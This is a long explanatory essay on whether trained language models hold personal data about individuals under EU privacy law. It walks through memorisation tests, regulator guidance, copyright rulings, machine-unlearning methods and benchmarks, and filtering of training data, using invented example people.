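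Output filters and limits on retrieval are closer to delisting. A developer could keep the bankruptcy out of answers about Maron and still allow it in answers about the café. The rule in *GC and Others* on the current legal position suggests that if a court later cleared Krol of wrongdoing, a chatbot that describes the inquiry should mention the ruling. A system that retrieves recent pages could do so, but a model that relied on its weights alone might have learned only about the accusation.

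The CJEU's 2022 ruling on inaccurate content is harder to apply to chatbots, because it depends on the person being able to identify a page that contains the error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen could easily have proved that he had not murdered his sons, but there was no page to delist, and a chatbot can word the same falsehood differently each time. The court's treatment of the small photographs is easier to apply. Like those photographs, a chatbot's one-sentence answer about Maron's bankruptcy reaches the reader without the article around it, so a court could weigh what that sentence contributes by itself.

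The Belgian order suggests a remedy for training data. A developer could replace Maron's name with an X in its own copy of the newspaper report and train on the rest. The model could still learn how a small café fails, and the newspaper's archive would stay unchanged. But the developer would also have to find the other copies of the report, and a reader who knows the town may recognise the owner without her name.

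## Whether a trained model holds information about a particular person

With web search turned off, a chatbot might quote a sentence from Ilse Maron's planning objection word for word. It might say that she once ran a café, in wording that appears on no web page. Or it might say that she is a woman, which anyone could guess from her first name. All three answers would be correct, but only the first two suggest that the model retained something about her. If the model can only guess, its weights contain nothing about her to erase.

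### Reciting, knowing and guessing

Researchers test for recitation by giving a model the opening of a training passage and checking whether it continues with the exact text. They can also plant a "canary" in the training data, such as a random number that nobody could guess, and later try to get the model to produce it. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) points out that canaries only help someone who controls the training. A company that only runs another developer's model can't plant any.

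An exact-match test misses facts that the model retains but words differently. To find these, researchers phrase the same fact in several ways and compare the model's responses to true and false versions.

To rule out guessing, they need a comparison with someone the model can't have learned about, such as a person with an invented name. If the model does just as well for that person, its success with Maron is little evidence that it learned about Maron. Staufer cites research in which large models guessed traits such as location and income from Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy.

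### How WikiMem tests for a fact

Staufer's dataset, WikiMem, covers 243 properties of people, such as occupation and place of birth, taken from the public database Wikidata. It contains more than 5,000 sentence templates and 100 false values for each property. A tester inserts a person's name and the true value into a template, then swaps in the false values and records the probability the model assigns to each version.

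Raw probabilities would be misleading, because "teacher" is a likely ending for almost any sentence about someone's job. Staufer therefore measures how much a name raises the probability of a value compared with the words "this person", and subtracts the average result for scrambled versions of the name ("Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe"). With the weighting Staufer uses, the "this person" terms cancel out, which leaves:

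score = ln p(value | real name) − average of ln p(value | scrambled name)

A high score means that this particular name makes the value more likely than a similar-looking name does. The table applies the formula to invented probabilities and uses only one scrambled version of each name.

| Candidate occupation | After the real name | After the scrambled name | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krol: politician (true) | 0.40 | 0.04 | 2.30 |
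| Krol: teacher | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Krol: nurse | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.69 |
| Maron: physiotherapist (true) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Maron: teacher | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.22 |
| Maron: nurse | 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.18 |

"Politician" ranks first for Anders Krol, so by this test the model has memorised his occupation. A separate measure of strength takes the 2.30 lead over the next candidate and expresses it in standard deviations. For Maron, "nurse" ranks first and her name does not raise the probability of "physiotherapist", so on this evidence the model has not learned that she is a physiotherapist.

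Staufer ran the test on 200 people, half with a high web presence and half with a low one. It covered five of the properties (occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship), each worded 11 ways. The 15 models had between 410 million and 70 billion parameters.

Every model had a higher memorisation rate for the well-known people. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, scored 38.8% for them and 22.4% for the others. Picking one of the 101 candidates at random would succeed about 1% of the time.

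Model size had a less consistent effect. The smallest model had a rate of 4.4% for the lesser-known people and retained nothing about 31 of the 100. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama had a rate of 18.7% for the same group, lower than that of the much smaller Llama model. The strength of memorisation still rose with size, so larger models may retain facts about people more firmly rather than retain more of them. Mistral-Small-24B, a fairly large model, showed no memorised facts for 46 of the lesser-known people. Staufer suspects that its developer had filtered the training data or removed duplicates.

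These rates come from a strict measure, on which a model scores higher if it gets a fact right consistently across wordings. If one successful wording is enough, Llama 3.1 8B exceeds 80% on every property for the well-known group. Staufer notes that this lenient count may be closer to what matters in law, because a stranger needs only one prompt that works. However, it also gives a model eleven chances to be right by luck.

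None of this tested people like Maron. Staufer drew even the low-presence group from Wikidata and ranked people by their Wikipedia coverage, so a typical member of that group is probably much better documented than a physiotherapist with a few dozen web pages.

### What an audit found about ordinary people

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) adapted the method to commercial models, which outsiders can usually question but not inspect. Their tool, LMP2, gives a model a sentence whose last word is cut off, such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", and tells it to complete the word. It does this with the first two characters of the true answer and with 20 random pairs of characters, using up to five wordings of the sentence for each.

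They first tested eight models on 100 famous people and 100 invented names. Most models answered much more consistently about the famous people. GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave famous people's dates of birth with a precision of at least 83%, far higher than guessing could achieve.

Then 303 EU residents used the tool to check what GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, associated with their names. They chose which facts to check and judged the answers themselves. GPT-4o was at least 60% accurate on 11 of 50 features. A follow-up paper, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026), repeats this figure. GPT-4o was right about gender 94% of the time, sexual orientation 84% and eye colour 72%. But it was right about where people lived only 29% of the time, their occupation 7% and their date of birth 4%. Participants also checked four phone numbers and nine medical conditions,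 and it got none of them right.

The features with high accuracy mostly have few possible answers or one very common answer. One example is the number of people the participant had killed. Models in the study usually answered zero, and GPT-4o was right for seven of the eight participants who asked.

Staufer and Morehouse argue that simple guessing can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4o also did fairly well on less common traits such as blue eyes. The tool's design weakens this argument. Its random letter pairs always contain a vowel, so the model could be given "bl" only if the participant's true answer began with those letters. A model given "eye color is bl" needs little or no information about the person to answer "blue". The tool does subtract the result for "this person", which may remove some of this advantage.

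They also found that accuracy was 61% for facts participants had seen online or put there, and 32% for other facts. The gap could be a sign of memorization, but it may also reflect the different kinds of facts in the two groups. Most participants who checked their gender said it was online, and gender is easy to guess from a name. Most who checked their occupation also said it was online, yet GPT-4o almost always got it wrong.

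The failures are more informative, because GPT-4o missed nearly all the participants' dates of birth even when given the first two characters of each, while the same method worked well for famous people. It probably had not retained most participants' dates, or at least couldn't retrieve them from a name alone. Adding a town or a job to the prompt might have helped, as Staufer and Morehouse expect, although in the WikiMem tests extra facts about a person lowered the memorisation rate. Newer and larger models may also retain more than GPT-4o did.

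### Why Krol is present and Maron may be absent

Thousands of pages connect Krol's name with the health ministry, in many different wordings, and each one pushes the weights towards the same association during training. Most of the details on Maron's pages appear only once. Grasshoff and colleagues explain that a model may never learn a given detail, because it has limited capacity and is trained on its data in random order. They conclude that anyone who wants to know what a model has stored must test the model itself. Finding Maron's name in the training data doesn't show whether the model has stored anything about her.

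One correct answer doesn't prove that a model holds information about a person, but it is much stronger evidence when there are many plausible alternatives. A model that gives Maron's street and house number has almost certainly learned them somewhere, while one that gives her language as that of the country where she lives may have learned nothing about her. A correct answer about her occupation falls in between. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is absent, because another wording of the question might bring it out.

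This uncertainty tends to favour developers, who can refuse a GDPR request if they show that they can't identify the person. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that this rule could become a "dangerous loophole" if regulators interpret it too broadly.

### Who can identify the person

Information is personal data only if it relates to a person whom someone can identify. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on identification in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte.

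The court held that such comments can be personal data for the Board, which can match the codes to names, but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of doing so. The Board still had to tell people that it would pass on their comments, because the court judged that duty from the Board's position when it collected them.

The ruling lends some support to VISCHER's view that the same model can hold personal data in one application and not in another. It is of little help to the developer of a public chatbot, because a user who asks about Maron has already typed her name. Unless she has namesakes, the remaining dispute is whether the model's answer draws on information about her.

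Developers who publish their weights face a further difficulty, because the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) treat data as personal for a company that is reasonably likely to pass it to someone who may be able to identify the people in it. The EDPB's list of those who might try to identify them includes journalists, neighbours and cybercriminals.

### Whether an answer draws on the person's data

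The same guidelines include a test that distinguishes memorized information from guesses. A dataset or model fails the EDPB's "No Inference" criterion if someone can use it to reach a conclusion that is specific and meaningful. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if its use could affect that person's rights or interests, and if it depends on the data being tested and could not have come from general knowledge or facts about the wider population.

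The EDPB explains this with the example of a man called John Smith. Someone produces one version of the data with his records and another without them, then tries to draw the same conclusion from each. If the conclusion can be drawn equally well from both, it doesn't depend on his records. To apply this test to Maron, a developer would train one model on all the data and another on everything except the pages about her. Both models would presumably identify her as a woman. If only the first could produce her address, its weights would contain information about her.

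A second training run for each person who complains would be far too expensive for a large model. If a developer can neither trace how the model reached an answer nor make this comparison, the EDPB lets the developer show that the answer could have come from general knowledge. One way to do that is to test the model with invented names. If it attributes the same language and eye colour to imaginary women called Ilse, those answers are weak evidence of what it learned from Maron's pages.

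A correct guess about Maron is personal data once the model has produced it, because it is information about her, but the guess doesn't make the model itself personal data. In the EDPB's example, someone can infer from "Green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, but the general statement doesn't become information about Connor. Maron could therefore have a claim against an accurate guess in an answer, but no claim to have the weights changed because of it.

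The EDPB also requires a conclusion to be reliable enough for someone to act on it. In another of its examples, the criterion isn't violated when someone infers the salaries of a large company's employees with reasonable precision but gets only one right with real confidence, and can't tell which. By the same reasoning, a model that invents an address for everyone and happens to be right about Maron probably hasn't revealed where she lives, because nobody reading the answer could know it was correct.

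Failing the criterion doesn't automatically make a model personal data, but the company must then investigate further. The guidelines are also not final. The EDPB opened them for consultation until 30 October 2026, according to the Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026).

### Two copyright rulings on what a model contains

Courts in Munich and London considered a similar question about copyright works within a week of each other in November 2025 and reached opposite results.

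The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine songs. On 11 November the court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models (translated by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025). It did not need to decide exactly how memorisation works. According to the law firm CMS, the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across many parameters, since the model could still produce them in recognisable form. The German exception for text and data mining did not cover this copying (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*).

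In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that it took place in the UK. It still argued that the model was an infringing copy "as soon as it is made", because copies of its pictures had been used in the training. The High Court rejected this argument on 4 November, holding that the weights had "never contained or stored an infringing copy" and were purely the product of learned patterns and features (quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, 2025).

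The rulings conflict less than they seem to. GEMA showed that simple prompts made the model output particular lyrics, while Getty's argument did not depend on anyone being able to recover a photograph. A model may well retain the words of a famous song but nothing recognisable of most pictures in its training data, much as it may retain Krol's career but not Maron's.

OpenAI appealed the German ruling to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), which thinks the case could eventually reach the EU's Court of Justice. Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, expected the appeal to focus on whether memorisation counts as reproduction. Getty also received permission to appeal in December 2025. Tobitt (2025) quotes the judge as saying that the point at issue had "potentially far-reaching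 ramifications for AI models". Getty was due to argue its case before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

Whatever the appeal courts decide, the cases bear on personal data only by analogy. Copyright protects the wording of a newspaper report but not the facts in it. A model that describes the failure of Maron's café in new words therefore gives out personal data about her without infringing copyright. Conversely, a model can recite an entire song without containing information about any real person.

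The Munich reasoning still helps someone argue that weights can contain personal data. The Hamburg regulator relies heavily on the idea that a model holds only mathematical relations between fragments of words, and the Munich court did not accept a similar defence for lyrics. But a court deciding Maron's case would also have to ask who could extract her address from the model and with how much effort, and neither copyright case was about those questions.

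## Whether one person can be removed from a trained model

Suppose tests show that a model can produce Ilse Maron's home address, and the developer agrees to remove it. The developer can't delete the address directly from the weights, so it has to either retrain the model without her data or adjust the existing weights and hope the result is close to what retraining would have produced.

### What counts as removal

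Xu and colleagues define the target formally. A training algorithm A turns a dataset D into weights, written A(D). The developer divides D into the forget set D_f, here everything about Maron, and the retain set D_r, which is everything else. An unlearning method U then changes the existing weights. Unlearning is exact if

U(A(D), D_f) has the same probability distribution as A(D_r).

The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. A developer that trained twice on the same retain set, with the documents in a different order, would get different weights each time, and either result would be acceptable. Matching answers to a list of test questions isn't enough, since two models that agree on those questions might differ on others.

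Most unlearning methods for language models try only to approximate a model retrained without the person's data. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the goal as making the unlearned model's output probabilities as close as possible to the retrained model's. Researchers can measure the difference in experiments small enough to train both models. The developer of a large commercial model usually can't, because it would have to do the retraining it wants to avoid.

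Both versions of the target allow the model to produce statements about Maron. If a retrained model would still predict that she is a woman, a perfectly unlearned model should too.

### Where one person's data ends

The definition assumes that somebody has already decided what belongs in the forget set, which is hard when the request is to forget a person. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) uses the example of Joe Biden. The fact that he was president appears in news articles, books and casual messages, and nobody could list every occurrence. It's also unclear whether a request to forget Biden covers details such as the colour of his cat.

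Maron's few dozen pages raise the same problem on a smaller scale. The newspaper report names her, but a follow-up might mention only "the café's former owner", and a friend's blog may call her Ilse. The charity run's results list hundreds of other runners, so the developer must delete either the whole page or one line of it. The hospital inquiry is harder still, because its findings would make little sense without the minister who signed the contract, and a model could identify that minister from a list of ministers.

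*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a narrow forget set (the data chosen for removal) leaves too much behind, while a broad one removes things nobody asked to remove. It also explains why even a well-chosen set may not protect the person. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one patient's records but keeps those of many similar patients. This meets the formal definition of unlearning exactly, but a user who types in the patient's age, address and other public details may still get a correct answer about the patient's health, because the model applies what it learned from the others.

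### Retraining in shards

Full retraining on the retain set meets the definition automatically, but no developer will do it for each request. *Forget Me Not?*, by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, cites 184,000 hours of processor time for the original training of a model with 7 billion parameters, a small model by current standards.

Sharded training, known as SISA (for "sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated"), reduces the computation needed for exact removal. The developer splits the training data into separate shards, trains one sub-model on each, and combines the sub-models' predictions to answer questions. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the sub-model whose shard contained it. Liu notes that with N shards of equal size, this takes 1/N of the computation of full retraining. With 20 shards, removing one document takes 5% of the computation of a full run.

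The saving mostly disappears when the request concerns a person. Suppose 60 documents name someone, and the developer assigned documents to 20 shards at random. Each document has a 19 in 20 chance of missing a given shard, so the chance that all 60 miss it is 0.95^60, or about 0.046. The person's documents would therefore appear in about 95% of the shards on average, and the developer would have to retrain about 19 of the 20 sub-models. Even ten documents would appear in about 40% of the shards. The thousands of documents that name Anders Krol would almost certainly appear in all of them.

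Slicing reduces the retraining a little. The developer trains each sub-model on its shard one slice at a time and saves a copy of the weights after each slice, so retraining can restart from the last copy made before the person's first document in that shard. But 60 documents spread over 20 shards average three per shard, and the first of three usually comes fairly early. If training goes through each shard once in order, the developer would still have to repeat roughly two thirds of the work.

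A developer could instead put everything about one person in the same shard. Hutson and colleagues describe a system called ARCANE, which groups data by subject instead of at random and reduced the time for a deletion on image collections from nearly 45 minutes to about three. Grouping by person would require developers to build an index of the population, which they say they don't want to do. It would also fail for any page that names two people, unless both people are in the same shard.

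Large language models don't work this way for other reasons too. According to *DP2Unlearning* (Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues, 2025), using more shards means each removal takes less computation, but training and answering questions take more, and the combined model gets worse because each sub-model is trained on less data. The developer also has to choose the method before training. Bogen and colleagues note that nobody can convert an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B.

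Al Mahmud and colleagues propose another way to prepare for removal requests. It uses differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. The developer trains a base model with this protection and keeps it, then trains a copy further on the unprotected data to recover the quality lost to the protection. After a request, the developer discards that copy and repeats only the later stage, starting from the saved base model and leaving out the person's data. In their experiments, this took about half as much computation as full retraining.

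A smaller value of ε means stronger protection. The guarantee applies to single documents, so it has the same difficulty as SISA. Under the standard rule for groups of records, a guarantee of ε = 1 for one document weakens to ε = 60 for a person with 60 documents. The inventors of differential privacy regard anything above 10 as too weak to be useful.

The remaining option is the periodic retraining that CNIL suggests, in which a developer handles many requests at once. Liu notes that many companies already retrain regularly to keep their models up to date, but the developer would still need to find Maron's documents.

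### Adjusting the weights that exist

Approximate methods start from the finished model and train it a little more, this time to make the unwanted text less likely. The simplest is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the training text, and gradient ascent reverses this by minimising

L_GA = E[log π_θ(y | x)] over the forget set.

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model with weights θ assigns to text y after the prompt x, and E is the average. If x is a question about where Maron lives and y is her address, each step makes the address less likely.

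The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the method keeps lowering it even after the address has become extremely unlikely. The weights it changes also serve other purposes, so if the developer doesn't stop in time, the model can lose the ability to write sensible text about anything.

Developers therefore usually add a term for the retain set:

L = L_forget + λ L_retain.

λ sets how much weight the retain set gets. The retain term can be ordinary training on retained text, or a penalty for changing the model's predictions on it. Both protect only what resembles the retained text the developer chose. If that text contains nothing about Maron's colleagues at the clinic, the retain term does little to preserve what the model learned about them.

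Negative preference optimisation (NPO) deals with the runaway problem in the forgetting term itself. Its loss, as Ren and colleagues give it, is

L_NPO = −(2/β) E[log σ(−β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)))].

π_ref is the original model's probability for the same text, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a setting above zero. The effect is easier to see from the size of each step. If r is the ratio π_θ/π_ref, an NPO step is 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times as large as a gradient-ascent step on the same text. At the start r is 1, so the steps are equal. With β = 1, once the address is ten times less likely than it was, the step has shrunk to 18% of the gradient-ascent step, and at a hundred times less likely it is 2%. The method slows down as it succeeds, so it tends to do less damage to the retain set.

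Other methods try to limit the damage by changing fewer weights. The developer estimates which parameters matter most for the forget set, removes or adjusts those, and freezes the ones that matter most for everything else. This protects the retain set well if the model stores Maron's address in weights that do little else, but developers can't assume that it does. A related method, representation misdirection (RMU), steers the model's internal signals towards random values when it processes the unwanted material. Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know", which Ren and colleagues classify as suppression because the information may remain in the model.

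All of these methods need data that a developer might prefer not to keep. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) points out that most methods use the forget set directly, so the company has to keep Maron's data after her deletion request in order to carry it out. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves that unlearning cannot work in general if the company keeps only the forget set and discards the rest of its training data. Several different datasets can produce nearly the same trained model but very different retrained models once the same records are removed. Someone who has only the trained model and the forget set can't tell which retrained model to aim for. The exception is when the model has memorised its training data, which privacy law aims to prevent.

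### Named people in image generators

Developers can use similar methods to stop an image generator from drawing someone by name. In *Selective Amnesia*, Heng and Soh (2023) retrained the image generator Stable Diffusion so that the names of Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie produced a generic middle-aged man and woman. *MACE* (2024) erased 100 celebrities from a single model and checked that it could still draw 100 others.

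Breaking the link between a name and a face is easier than removing the face. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods* (Pham and colleagues, 2023) showed that several models could still produce what their developers had tried to erase when prompted without the usual words. Retraining a model without the person's pictures may not remove the face either. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures. It can still draw something like Mickey Mouse, because the character appears in people's personal photographs. Krol may likewise be in the background of other people's pictures, with captions that don't mention him.

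This kind of erasure would do almost nothing for Maron, because a user can upload her staff photograph. The same problem arises with voice generators that copy a voice from a short recording.

### Early tests on invented and famous people

The best-known early test, TOFU (2024), used 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Because the authors didn't exist, no model could have learned about them beforehand. Researchers trained a model on all 4,000 questions and answers, tried to remove some of the authors, and compared the result with a model trained without data on those authors. None of the methods in the original study came close to matching that model.

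Real people are harder to remove because nobody knows which of a model's training documents mention them. RWKU (2024) targeted 200 famous people and gave the unlearning method only a name and the trained model, with no forget set or retain set. It tested the results with more than 13,000 questions, including questions about the targets worded to get around the unlearning and questions about closely related people and facts. Methods that did well on direct questions often failed on the disguised ones or made answers about related subjects worse.

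TOFU can compare its results with a retrained model, but it tests a model recently trained on a few thousand questions about imaginary authors, which isn't much like one that learned about Krol from thousands of web pages. RWKU tests realistic knowledge but has no retrained model for comparison.

### PrivUn and what comes back

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 unlearning methods on personal details, such as email addresses, from about 500,000 emails that a US regulator had made public after the energy company Enron failed. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the emails and some news articles, and a second model on the news alone for comparison. They then asked each unlearned model for the details directly, trained it a little further, and checked how much returned.

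The table shows some results for a version of the test in which the unlearning method received only a fifth of the details. The news score measures how closely the model's answers about retained news articles match the correct ones.

| Model | Details given when asked directly | Details recovered after further training | News score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | three fifths | 27.4 |
| Retrained without the emails | 0.02% | about an eighth | 26.7 |
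| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | over half | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% | over half | 23.8 |
| Training towards a substitute answer (DPO) | 0% | two thirds | 10.0 |
| RMU | 0% | under a fifth | 8.4 |

Gradient ascent did well on all but the last test. It reduced direct leaks by about 97% and left the news score almost unchanged, but most of the details could still be recovered after further training. The retrained model is the baseline for this test. It had never seen the emails, yet it still produced about an eighth of the details after further training, presumably because work addresses follow patterns that a model can pick up from a few examples. A result well above an eighth is a sign that the information had stayed in the weights.

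Only RMU came close to the retrained model on recovery. It ruined the model's answers about the news, although the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by just two points. Some methods made things worse, including one that trained the model on mismatched answers and raised direct leaks from 14.5% to as much as 41%.

Chen and colleagues compared the models layer by layer and found that most methods had mainly changed the final layers, which would explain why the details came back so easily. Their own method, which acts on several layers at once, reduced recovery to about 30% with much less damage than RMU. They found a similar pattern with birthplaces and dates of birth from TOFU, where gradient ascent stopped all direct leaks but about a quarter of the facts returned. They also cite work in which compression, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, brought back much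 of what a model had supposedly forgotten. People routinely compress models to run them on cheaper hardware, so the information could return without anyone trying to recover it.

The methods also suppressed details they hadn't been given, almost exactly as much as those they had. How much forgetting one detail affected another depended on whether the two would push the weights in similar directions during training, with a correlation of 0.73 for gradient ascent. Chen and colleagues had expected forgetting one employee to affect the people who wrote to that employee, but they found no such connection. The spread was welcome in this experiment because the other details were private too. In a real model, removing Maron might also weaken correct public information about a stranger, and nobody could use her list of acquaintances to work out whom to check.

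### ShadowBench and questions without a name

Most tests ask about a person by name, but *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) describes the person without naming them. Each question gives one fact about "the subject" and asks the model to pick another fact about the same person from several options. The wrong options are facts about people of the same gender and field, born within 25 years of the subject, so the model can't find the answer by elimination.

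Maharjan and Liu used 300 questions and answers to make two 8-billion-parameter models forget Elon Musk. They then tested the models on questions that the original versions had answered correctly by identifying him. After unlearning, Qwen3 still answered 58% to 69% of them correctly, depending on the method. The reasoning it wrote out before answering contained Musk's name in about nine cases out of ten. In one example, it connected the Hyperloop, a transport idea of Musk's, with his company Neuralink through Musk himself.

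The gradient ascent result is weaker evidence than the NPO result, because gradient ascent hardly changed how closely Qwen3's answers to direct questions matched the correct ones (the score fell from 0.31 to 0.27), although it made the correct answers much less probable. NPO cut that score to 0.11, and the model still named Musk in 92% of its reasoning.

Llama 3 seemed to forget more, scoring 35% to 40%, but it also lost about half or more of its accuracy on people related to Musk and became much worse at predicting text in general. Qwen3 lost about a quarter of its accuracy on related people. One person's removal request would therefore also have made the models less accurate about colleagues and rivals who had not asked to be removed.

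The study extended the NPO test to other people in technology, tennis and film. Popular people's names appeared in the models' reasoning more than 74% of the time, but obscure people's names never did. The models still answered 60% to 90% of the questions about obscure people correctly, apparently by linking one fact directly to another. If so, a filter that searches for a person's name would not detect this. However, these obscure people all have Wikipedia articles of at least 15 sentences, so the finding may not apply to Maron, about whom a model may have few facts to link.

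### Whether the tests measure forgetting

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of this kind can overstate or understate how much a model has forgotten. A test that trains the model further, or gives it an optimised prompt, may teach it the answers it is supposed to have forgotten.

One study used a 100-token prompt to recover answers to a multiple-choice test. Researchers later calculated that a prompt of that length can carry about 1,500 bits of information, and that specifying the answers the model got right takes about 1,430. The prompt could therefore, in principle, have contained the answers. In their own experiment, such a prompt raised the score of a model that had never undergone unlearning from 40% to 54%. Nothing had been hidden in that model, so the rise showed that a prompt can add knowledge as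 well as uncover it.

TOFU has a related flaw. Feng and colleagues trained a small model on questions about some of the invented authors, and it got better at questions about authors it had never seen. The invented biographies evidently share patterns, so a model can seem to retain information about an author when it has only learned what TOFU's authors tend to be like.

Results also depend on the format of the test. One method of recovering knowledge nearly restored the model's original score when researchers measured the probability of each answer letter, but did little when the model had to write out its answer. A developer or critic could therefore make the same unlearning look more or less effective by choosing the format.

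This criticism came before PrivUn and ShadowBench, and it affects them differently. PrivUn trains its models further, which is the step that Feng and colleagues distrust, but its retrained model went through the same step and recovered only an eighth, compared with over half for the unlearned models. Re-teaching alone can't explain that gap. ShadowBench trains nothing after the unlearning, so its questions can't put Musk's name into a model, but it relies on multiple choice and has no retrained model for comparison. I would therefore put more weight on PrivUn's result, that common methods leave much of the information in place, than on ShadowBench's exact percentages.

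### What the law can reasonably expect

Bogen and colleagues conclude that unlearning can't do what lawyers and legislators hope, and that better algorithms won't fully close the gap. Removing data doesn't control a model's outputs, because the model can generalise from what remains, and blocking an output leaves the data in place. Neither method controls how people use the answers, and both can damage material they weren't meant to affect. They recommend that judges and policymakers treat unlearning as one imperfect measure and decide what counts as a reasonable best effort.

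Hutson and colleagues develop that idea into a developer's best reply. Regulators have not yet said how complete forgetting must be, and they might accept a "reasonable effort". A developer could meet that standard by using the best current methods and showing that the model no longer predictably reveals the person's information, even if a remote chance of disclosure remains. Al Mahmud and colleagues add that the GDPR does not require complete removal, because anonymizing the data would be enough. But they think approximate methods without a formal guarantee do not satisfy the right to erasure.

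The reply works quite well for Maron if the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Her main fear is that a stranger will type in her name and read her address, and PrivUn suggests that even gradient ascent can make this much rarer. The reply works badly if the developer publishes the weights or lets customers train the model further, because the details returned under those conditions. Maron would also welcome the limit that Hutson and colleagues set, since they expect regulators to find that the developer has not complied if the model can still produce her exact address after the unlearning.

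A person who asks to be removed from a model would have trouble checking that it was done. With sharded training, an auditor can repeat the deletion and see whether the same weights result, but approximate methods don't allow this check. Liu explains that different datasets can in principle produce identical weights, so no one can prove from the weights alone that a developer left a person out. Removing someone from a model also doesn't remove them from copies that other companies have already adapted, and each copy would need its own correction.

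### What removal does to other people

Removing one person's data can expose someone else's. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) named this effect and reported experiments in which researchers removed the training examples most vulnerable to privacy attacks. A new layer of previously safe examples then became vulnerable.

*What can we learn from Data Leakage and Unlearning for Law?* (2023) found the same effect with email addresses in a small language model. The researchers identified 44 addresses that the model leaked and retrained it without them. It then leaked 20 addresses that it had not leaked before, most of them similar to the deleted ones. Fewer people were exposed overall, but the 20 newly exposed people had made no request.

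*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that removal can have this effect, using larger models and repeating the experiments five times. It also found that adding personal details to the training data could make a model leak up to about 7.5 times as many of the other personal details.

Overlapping text seems to explain part of this. A model that doesn't reproduce an address right after training on it may start to do so after training on other addresses with the same first name. When Borkar and colleagues removed the overlapping text, all but 10 of 177 such addresses stopped leaking. They also stress the role of chance, since models constantly forget some addresses and memorize others during training. Some of the 20 newly leaked addresses in the 2023 study might therefore have appeared even if the model had been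 retrained without deleting anything.

Approximate methods can have similar side effects. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested five of them and found that, after unlearning, an attacker could more easily tell whether a retained person's data had been in the training set.

Removal can also harm the privacy of the person who asks for it. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) showed that someone who compares a model's answers before and after a deletion can sometimes work out whose data was deleted. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) found that even exact unlearning can help an attacker recover the deleted text if the old version of a language model is still available. A developer that publishes its weights can't recall the old version, so removing someone from the new version may draw attention to what the old one contains.

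These findings complicate how developers answer requests. A developer might test its model, find no trace of Maron and truthfully tell her there is nothing to remove. If it later deletes the data of a few hundred other people and retrains, that answer may no longer be true. The developer would have to test the new model for people whose data it kept as well as those whose data it deleted, and Maron would have no reason to ask again.

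## Whether a person can be left out before training

If nothing about Ilse Maron enters the training data, the developer has nothing to remove from the weights later and avoids most of the trouble with unlearning, including checking whether it worked. The difficulty is instead in finding the material about her in the dataset before training.

### Finding one person in a training set

The developer has to find the documents that might describe Maron, then decide which of them actually do. Searching for her name is not reliable for either step, because some documents describe her without naming her and others are about people who share her name.

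Suppose a training set contains 40 documents about her. Her full name appears in 26 of them, and 18 of those also mention her town, her clinic or her café. She appears as "I. Maron" in five lists and official notices. Seven documents refer to her only by a first name, a nickname, a job title or a description such as "the café's former owner", and two are photographs with no names in their captions. The set also contains 30 documents about other women called Ilse Maron, most of them about a retired opera singer, and 25 about other people who appear as "I. Maron". With these invented numbers, three simple filters would give the following results.

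| The filter removes documents with | Removed, about Maron | Missed, about Maron | Wrongly removed, about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ilse Maron" | 26 | 14 | 30 |
| "Ilse Maron" or "I. Maron" | 31 | 9 | 55 |
| "Ilse Maron" and her town, clinic or café | 18 | 22 | 1 |

The planning objection, which gives Maron's home address, calls her "I. Maron", so only the filter that also searches for the initial catches it. That filter also deletes 55 documents about people who never asked to be left out, including nearly everything about the opera singer. A filter that requires a known detail about Maron keeps the documents about the singer, except for one review of a concert she gave in Maron's town, but it misses more than half of the documents about Maron.

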